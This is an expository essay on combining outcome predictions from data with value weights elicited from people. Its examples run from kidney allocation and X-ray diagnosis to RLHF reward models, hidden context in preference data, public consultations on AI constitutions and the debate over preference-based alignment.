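A hospital that asks people what matters to them still has to predict what each option would bring. The main way to combine the two is to let records supply the predictions and people supply the weights. An analyst uses data on past cases to predict the outcomes of each option, such as years of life gained, multiplies each prediction by a weight estimated from people's answers, and adds up the results:

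V(a) = w₁ŷ₁(a) + w₂ŷ₂(a) + …

where ŷ₁(a) is the amount of the first outcome that the model predicts for option a, and w₁ is how much each unit of it counts.

Suppose one kidney would suit two patients. Patient A would gain 12 years of life and has waited 2 years, while patient B would gain 9 and has waited 7. If each year of life gained counts as 1 point and each year of waiting as v points, A scores 12 + 2v and B scores 9 + 7v. A scores higher only if v is below 0.6. A committee that values a year of waiting at half a year of life would therefore choose A, and one that values it at two-thirds of a year would choose B.

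Now suppose the model has underestimated B, who would really gain 11 years. The threshold falls to 0.2, so a committee with a v of 0.5 should have chosen B by its own standards. An error in v can change the decision just as easily. The prediction has to be checked against transplant records and v against people's views on fairness, since neither source would reveal the other error.

An analyst can use the threshold to see where more effort would help. If people's answers put v between 0.3 and 0.5, a more precise estimate of v won't affect the choice between A and B, but a better prediction of B's gain might.

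### Trade-offs at Instagram

Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020), in *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested this combination of elicited values and recorded data on the settings of a recommendation system at Instagram. An experiment can show how a new setting changes several measures of success, but an engineer must decide whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. One model therefore learned from past experiments how the settings affected five measures, and a separate model learned an engineer's trade-offs from the engineer's choices between pairs of results.

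To model the engineer's trade-offs, the researchers compared a weighted sum with a more flexible model, in which an extra unit of a measure can matter more at some levels than at others. When the engineer compared pairs of results drawn at random from past experiments, both models matched 90% of the answers. But the engineer pointed out that many of these choices would never come up, because both results were bad. The researchers then used the predictions to find results that were good and achievable, and collected 119 comparisons between them. The weighted sum matched 82% of these answers and the flexible model matched 87%.

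Models trained on the random pairs did only slightly better than chance on the realistic ones. Weights that fit easy questions may therefore fail on close decisions. Records can help a researcher choose better questions. But the evidence comes from one engineer, and the gap between 82% and 87% is about six answers. Instagram's users, who would see the recommendations, did not help set the weights.

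### Where the division fails

Choosing which outcomes to predict is itself a value judgement. If nobody predicts whether a patient will be able to care for her children, that outcome has no effect on the decision, however much the public would have cared about it. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy label for medical need went wrong at this stage. Asking people to weight the outcomes would not have corrected the error if the only outcomes they could weight were different kinds of cost.

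The weights can also include predictions, as the doctors' weight for length of pregnancy may have in the study of premature babies. If an analyst added a statistical prediction of survival to those weights, they would count the same risk twice. To avoid this, researchers have to describe the outcomes to people directly, for example by asking them to compare specified chances of survival and disability.

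A single predicted number can hide a difference that people care about. One treatment might give a patient ten more years of life for certain, and another an equal chance of twenty years or none. Both average ten years, so the formula scores them equally whatever the weight. An analyst can fix this by predicting the whole range of outcomes and asking people how they feel about the gamble.

Some people may refuse to put the outcomes on one scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept a single score for decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where most people can say how much comfort is worth an extra hour. They think a single score is generally inadequate for sharp moral dilemmas. Allocating a kidney is closer to this second kind of decision.

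### Using human judgement only where it helps

People can supply facts as well as weights, and a system could use their knowledge only in the cases where it improves the predictions. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a four-step method for finding those cases.

1. Choose a class of algorithms that would be practical for the task.
2. Divide past cases into groups within which none of these algorithms can predict who has the outcome and who doesn't.
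3. Within each group, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement.
4. When a new case arrives, find its group and apply that group's formula.

ExpertTest, the earlier method for detecting private information, compared people whose records were identical or nearly so. No two X-rays are identical, so the new method requires only that the algorithms cannot usefully tell the cases apart. A group S meets this condition if, for every algorithm f in the class,

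|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where X is the recorded data, Y the outcome and α a small number. The covariance measures whether the algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcome, so a value near zero means that the predictions are almost useless within the group.

Suppose such a group has 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. An algorithm can do no better than predict a 50% chance of disease for each patient, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor correctly identifies 40 of the 50 sick patients and 40 of the 50 healthy ones. If the system predicts 80% for everyone she calls sick and 20% for the rest, the error falls to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.15, which gives 0.09. If the doctor had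 been guessing, the covariance would be zero and the formula would give her judgement no weight.

They tried the method on detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis to every patient in a group of 148. The table converts the published percentages for this group into numbers of patients.

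| | Collapsed lungs identified (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists beat every algorithm in this group. This is true when performance is measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for making the same diagnosis every time. But two of the radiologists made only as many correct diagnoses as the algorithms, and the third made fewer, because all three missed collapsed lungs that the algorithms detected.

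The radiologists' readings are more useful as evidence than as final diagnoses. Radiologist 1 cleared 35 patients, of whom 17 (49%) had a collapsed lung, and diagnosed a collapsed lung in another 113, of whom 89 (79%) had one. The algorithms' diagnoses can't distinguish between these 148 patients, so without a radiologist the best estimate of each patient's risk is 72%. Whether a 49% risk is low enough to send someone home depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to order an unnecessary scan, and a hospital can't learn that from X-rays.

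The hospital would know in advance which patients belonged to this group, so it could send only their images to a radiologist. But it might not think to do so, because the algorithms all agreed, and people usually ask for a second opinion when algorithms disagree. Algorithms can agree and still be wrong, since those trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

The researchers counted the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, so the three may have matched it partly because radiologists share the same habits, a weakness that is hard to remove. But the three saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who had also examined the patient might have added more. The pattern was similar for two of the four other conditions the researchers tested, and there was too little data on the other two to tell.

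In another test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed whether each group had escaped. A model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The best set of human judges, some of whom had seen labelled examples first, was right 67.3% of the time. But among photographs that the model could not distinguish, people's guesses still gave information about which groups had escaped.

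*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies the same idea to the patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. It sorts them into 669 groups, with identical records within each group, and again finds that doctors' decisions seem to add information.

In practice, doctors often decide when to use an algorithm. One doctor may ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure because she thinks it underestimates their risk, and another may ignore it for patients over 65. The two doctors therefore use the score for different groups of patients, and a different score would be most accurate for each group. Alur and colleagues show how to build one score that is nearly the best available for every such doctor, provided that the doctors follow fairly simple rules in deciding when to ignore it. If doctors overrule the score in arbitrary ways, no practical amount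 of data is enough to build such a score.

The approach assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict and that predictions don't affect that outcome. It improves the prediction ŷ in the formula but doesn't change the weights. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture aims such as fairness.

### How language models combine the two

Language models are probably the largest systems that combine records with people's judgements. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This model can continue a document but is not yet a useful assistant, so the developer then uses people's judgements to make it answer in ways those people approve of.

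The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare two or more responses to the same request. The developer uses their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, to train a reward model that can score any response, then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Anthropic introduced an alternative called constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles and has a language model judge which response fits them better.

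This division is much less tidy than the one in the kidney example. Pretraining text contains moral arguments as well as facts. An annotator may prefer a response because she thinks it is true, because she likes its tone, or because she is following instructions to reward short answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that, in all methods based on feedback, picking one response doesn't record the reason for the choice or show how the annotator balanced conflicting principles.

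Annotators' role is often unclear. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could check, provide independent evidence about some moral or social fact, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. The role affects what a developer should do when annotators disagree. If they are extending the designers' judgement, one of them has misapplied the instructions. If they are providing evidence, averaging their answers may cancel out mistakes. If they have authority, a minority answer isn't a mistake, and averaging lets the majority override it.

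### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when annotators' choices depend on information the reward model doesn't have, called hidden context. In its example, a company asks students whether they want its college admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income Americans. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% need it badly. The table gives invented values for each group.

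| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Leave it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant does more good on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model therefore scores the response without the grant higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The developer then trains the chatbot to leave the grant out, and the students who need it may never hear of it.

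More comparisons would not help. If hearing about the grant made each high-income student worse off by 5 points instead of 1, leaving it out would be better on average, by 4 points to 2, but the students would still choose in the same proportions, 80% to 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited data.

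The problem is milder if the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every response in the same way, because the reward model then ranks responses by their average value. But averaging isn't always desirable, since it can favour people with the most extreme preferences. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because a few fanatics might care more about an answer than everyone else put together.

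In the grant example, the chatbot could solve the problem by asking students whether they were worried about paying for college and mentioning the grant only to those who said yes. The company had consulted both groups, but its reward model could not connect their answers to their circumstances.

When there are more than two responses, a reward model ranks them by their average win rate against the others, assuming that annotators see all pairs equally often. This matches a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, while the other 40 rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one third. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The medium answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%, so it comes first even though most annotators prefer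 the short answer.

If the 60 annotators pretended to like the medium answer least, its average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. Annotators can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. One paid worker among thousands would gain little by doing so, but an organised group might gain a lot.

### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward model without information about which standard each annotator had used.

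They then checked which responses the reward models scored higher when a user had tried to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, such as instructions for a crime. For harmless requests, the table also shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response people had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
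| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, lowest plausible score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A model trained only on harmlessness is no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. Mixing the data gives a compromise that still favours the harmful response a quarter of the time. In the last row, the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, so a response had to do well by both standards. This nearly halved the failures and reduced helpfulness only slightly.

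The range alone was not enough. When the researchers used its middle, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary method. They also tested only reward models, not finished chatbots, and both have improved since 2023. The more lasting limitation is that a wide range shows only that people disagree, so a developer would need to ask them why.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who had described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. But by truthfulness, some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and a few that it should be willing to give unpopular views. A reward model would record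 all of them as preferring the more truthful answer, even when they would disagree about which answer that was.

Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which people can't express by choosing between two responses. The answers averaged about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and they came from English-speaking online workers. Sorting them was partly subjective, as two people who independently classified a sample agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49).

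### Asking the public

AI companies have tried asking the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

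Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public version for its commercial models, but the project led it to add a principle on disability rights to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the public's version was the only participatory constitution they could find, and that only people in the United States took part.

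OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that led to some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August, with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

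Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and gave reasons. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

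The 80% is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would score 50%. As OpenAI acknowledges, developers had also trained the ranking model on human preferences, so part of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the document.

Researchers tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and checked whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher worked out that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading every answer by hand would not work for a much larger group.

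OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidance on political content but declined or postponed requests to allow erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. It had reason to be cautious, because participants judged each response separately and did not have to consider the effects of millions of people using the same feature. But it didn't go back to ask participants about those risks or whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. On Coyne's account, the participants provided evidence but had no authority.

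OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind. Other organisations have consulted people more widely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, in which people from several countries agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean teaching adapted to each student. If the organisers had only counted votes for "accessible", they would have missed this difference.

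### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better surveys will not solve the underlying problem, because AI developers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In the opposing view, which they call "preferentist", people's preferences represent their values, rational agents try to satisfy preferences as far as possible, and a good AI system does the same for one person's preferences or for everyone's combined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead.

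The preferentist view has a theorem on its side. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a group of people who share the same beliefs and whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. If a decision-maker also satisfies the axioms, and prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …

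This resembles the formula for the two kidney patients, except that each weight now belongs to a person instead of an outcome. Harsanyi thought the weights should all be equal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms, but their main objection is that preferences are not basic. People form them from their values and reasons, and often change them. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has always had poor medical care may ask for very little. And nobody else is obliged to help satisfy some preferences, such as a wish to hurt someone. So knowing what a person prefers is not enough to tell whether an AI system should help her get it.

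One proposal is that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit that it doesn't know everything a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, respect the values behind their requests, and refuse to help them harm others. It would still have to learn what each user prefers, but it would not treat those preferences as its final standard.

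They also think that RLHF already works this way, although developers describe it differently. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so their choices are data about a standard. This affects whom to ask and how to combine the answers. If the question is whether a joke demeans a minority, the judgment of a majority that has never noticed the insult is poor evidence, and a developer might do better to consult the people the joke targets.

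Pattison, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defends preference-based methods in a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. He compares them to approaches to justice that try to reduce obvious wrongs without first describing a perfectly just society. On this view, RLHF's reliance on local comparisons and constant revision is a strength. A developer can see that one response is worse than another, and correct it, before anyone has agreed on what an ideal assistant is. Negotiating a full set of standards with everyone affected could take far longer, and people may never agree.

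This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that developers must settle the ideal first, but it is less effective against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want standards for particular roles rather than a complete theory of justice. Pattison says that these methods produce measurable improvements by targeting clear harms, but measuring an improvement requires some standard of harm. In the grant example, a chatbot that never mentioned the grant would score as an improvement under the reward model, and the students who could not afford college probably wouldn't agree.

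Setting standards still requires asking people. Somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and if the people affected are to agree on it, they have to state their views and make trade-offs between them, much as they would in a survey. A preferentist could say that these views are simply preferences about how AI systems should behave.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would limit what such agreement can settle. They argue that every AI system should be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful whatever people prefer, and that users and cultures should be free to differ on the rest. Accuracy is a strong candidate for such a rule, because how long a kidney lasts doesn't depend on what people believe. Lawfulness is more open to dispute, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

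The dispute affects how researchers word their questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. The same people might answer differently if asked whether a chatbot ought to do this without the author's permission, and a developer who had asked only the first question would not know. In OpenAI's study, participants ranked the responses by their own preferences.
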